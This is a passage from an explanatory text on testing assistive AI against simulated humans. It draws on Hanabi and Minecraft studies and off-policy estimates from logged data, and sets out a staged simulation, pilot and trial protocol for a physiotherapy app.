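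Shared data can cause the same problem as shared theory. Dizdarević and colleagues also trained an agent with an imitation of people based on their full collection of Hanabi games instead of the small released part. This agent averaged 18.80 with three players, compared with 11.89 for the agent in the earlier table. The extra data probably produced a better human model. But the researchers built the test proxies from the same full collection, so the agent may also have benefited from quirks in the recordings that other people don't share. They guard against a related problem by keeping the proxies on their own server. Other developers must register an experiment in advance and get only one run of 1,000 games, so they can't keep adjusting an agent until it suits the proxies.

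Another way to reduce the dependence on simulated people is to reuse records of decisions that an earlier assistant made partly at random. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) does this for choosing exercises. The basic estimate of a new policy's value is the average over all recorded decisions of

reward × (new policy's probability of the action) / (old policy's probability of the action)

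Suppose an old version of the physiotherapy app offered a badge on a random quarter of days, and patients exercised on 40% of those days. To estimate how often patients would exercise if offered a badge every day, a developer counts each badge day four times and ignores the other days. Out of 1,000 days, 250 were badge days, and patients exercised on 100 of them, so the estimate is 100 × 4 / 1,000 = 40%.

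This requires no theory of why patients exercise, but it assumes that a badge works as well every day as it did on one day in four, and patients may get tired of daily badges. To test that directly, the developer would need records of patients who happened to get badges many days in a row, but the old app would have given badges on ten straight days in only about one in a million ten-day periods. The exercise-choosing program avoids this problem by scoring each choice immediately on whether the exercise was suitably difficult, so it does not measure how much students eventually learn.

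### Fitting simulated humans to data

Laidlaw and colleagues needed a human model to train their Minecraft assistant, so they compared eight. Two maximise reward, three imitate recorded players, and three combine imitation with planning. In half of the recordings, people built alone, and in the other half, an experienced player helped them. The table gives the results for four of the models. A lower cross entropy means better predictions of people's next actions.

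| Human model | Cross entropy when building with a helper | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.24 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitates all recordings | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitates all recordings and plans | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model that imitated people predicted single actions best but built only about half as fast as people, because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning made its predictions slightly worse but brought its speed much closer to that of people. Developers should therefore check a human model over whole episodes as well as one action at a time.

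The researchers then trained an assistant on each of the eight models and tested it with the others for 100 episodes per pair. The assistants trained on models that combine imitation with planning seemed to do best overall. Of these models, the researchers chose the one that had learned from all the recordings. The assistant trained on it reduced the simulated human's building actions from 245 to 179. A second assistant, trained to imitate the experienced player, reduced them only to 241.

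In the study with people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone, once with each of the two assistants, and once with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5 and the new one's 3.1, the same ranking as in the simulation. They were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant removed other wrong ones.

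This is a good result for a human model based on only 18 recorded episodes. But the two assistants were so different that even a crude simulation might have ranked them correctly. Distinguishing the assistants trained on the best three human models would have been a harder test, but only one of those assistants was tried with people.

A health app's developers can follow the same steps, starting with records from patients who don't yet have the app. They choose the settings for the simulated patient that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Often several settings fit equally well, as with the impatient man and the man in pain, who both exercise only when they are close to recovery. The developers should then keep them all, because a single choice may be right only by luck.

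Next, the developers check the simulated patients against data they did not use for fitting. They should set aside whole patients instead of some days from every patient, because one patient's days resemble each other and would make the predictions look too good. At a minimum, the simulated patients should predict better than the overall average does. If 45% of days in the data include exercise, a simulator that can't beat a constant prediction of 45% captures nothing useful about individuals. The developers can also set aside a condition, as Meshi and colleagues did with their bad shopping assistant, to test whether the simulator predicts how people react to something new.

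When several human models remain plausible, the developers can mix them and adjust the weights as evidence arrives. Suppose a patient is four steps from recovery. The impatience model predicts that he will exercise on 70% of the days when he gets a badge, and the pain model predicts 20%. If both start with a weight of 50% and he exercises on three of five badge days, the weights become 86% for impatience and 14% for pain. But the weights add up to 100% even if both models are wrong. He may have exercised on those three days because his daughter was visiting. The developers should also check how well the mixture as a whole predicts what he does next.

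A small pilot then shows how real patients react to the app. Suppose the simulation predicted that the app would increase the share of days with exercise by 15 percentage points, but the 20 patients in the pilot increased theirs by an average of 3 points. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 12. The prediction was too optimistic, but the pilot can't show whether the app helps slightly or does harm. If the developers trust the simulation as much as they would trust another 20 patients, they would average the two results and estimate an increase of 9 points. It would be safer to find out why the prediction failed before averaging, because the same mistake probably affects the simulation's other results.

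### A staged protocol for the physiotherapy app

The developers should first agree with patients and physiotherapists on what counts as help. They might choose the share of patients who can raise their arm to shoulder height after three months, and the patients' own opinion of the app. They should also write down how much harm they will accept, which patients they expect to benefit, and what result would end each stage. If the patients and physiotherapists can't agree on a score, the project stops here, because every later result depends on that score.

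In the first round of simulation, the developers test the app with patients who are impatient, in pain, prone to procrastinate, quickly bored by messages, or mistaken about which exercises are safe. They also include patients with every pair of these traits and some who need no help, and they train the app several times with different random seeds. They compare it with no app and with a fixed daily reminder. They redesign the app if, under any plausible mix of patients, it leaves more than 1% of simulated patients worse off than they would be without it. They also redesign it if it does no better than the reminder, which is cheaper and easier to understand.

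A second team then writes a different kind of simulated patient without seeing the first team's work. They also search for natural-looking behaviour that makes the app fail. If the app's advantage over no app disappears with the new patients, that advantage probably depended on an assumption the first team built into both training and test. If the search finds that the app urges a patient to continue when his replies suggest a new injury, the developers stop until they have fixed the problem, however rare it seems.

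The developers involve patients only after this. Forty people with injured shoulders record their exercises for four weeks without the app. They also answer questions about choosing money now or later, rate the discomfort of each session, and say what they think each exercise does. The developers fit the simulated patients to 30 of these people and try to predict the other ten. If the predictions are no better than the overall average, or if more than two of the 40 people fall outside the simulated range, the developers return to simulation with new simulated patients. Even if exactly two fall outside, the true share of patients outside the range could be as high as 15%.

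Twenty other patients then use the app for six weeks, with a weekly call from a physiotherapist. On some days the app decides at random whether to send a message, so the developers can measure the messages' effect. The developers stop the pilot if four of the 20 patients quit because of pain, which is the rule worked out earlier for a condition in which 5% normally do. If the patients respond much less than the simulation predicted, as in the example of 3 points instead of 15, the developers postpone the trial. They look for the cause, correct the human model, retrain the app and repeat the pilot with new patients.

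The full trial randomly assigns patients to the app or to their usual care. Detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 60% takes about 776 people, or 913 if 15% are expected to drop out. The researchers count everyone who drops out, because patients who delete the app may be the ones it served worst. A separate committee reviews injuries during the trial and can end it early. The researchers recruit enough impatient patients and patients in severe pain to estimate the effect on each group.

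At three months, the researchers switch the app off for half of its users and test everyone again four weeks later. If those patients now exercise less than patients who never had the app, they have come to depend on it, and the developers should not release it in that form. The simulated patients could have shown this dependence only if the developers had included it as a possibility. The developers should also withhold the app from any group named in advance, such as patients in severe pain, that recovered less well with it than with usual care.
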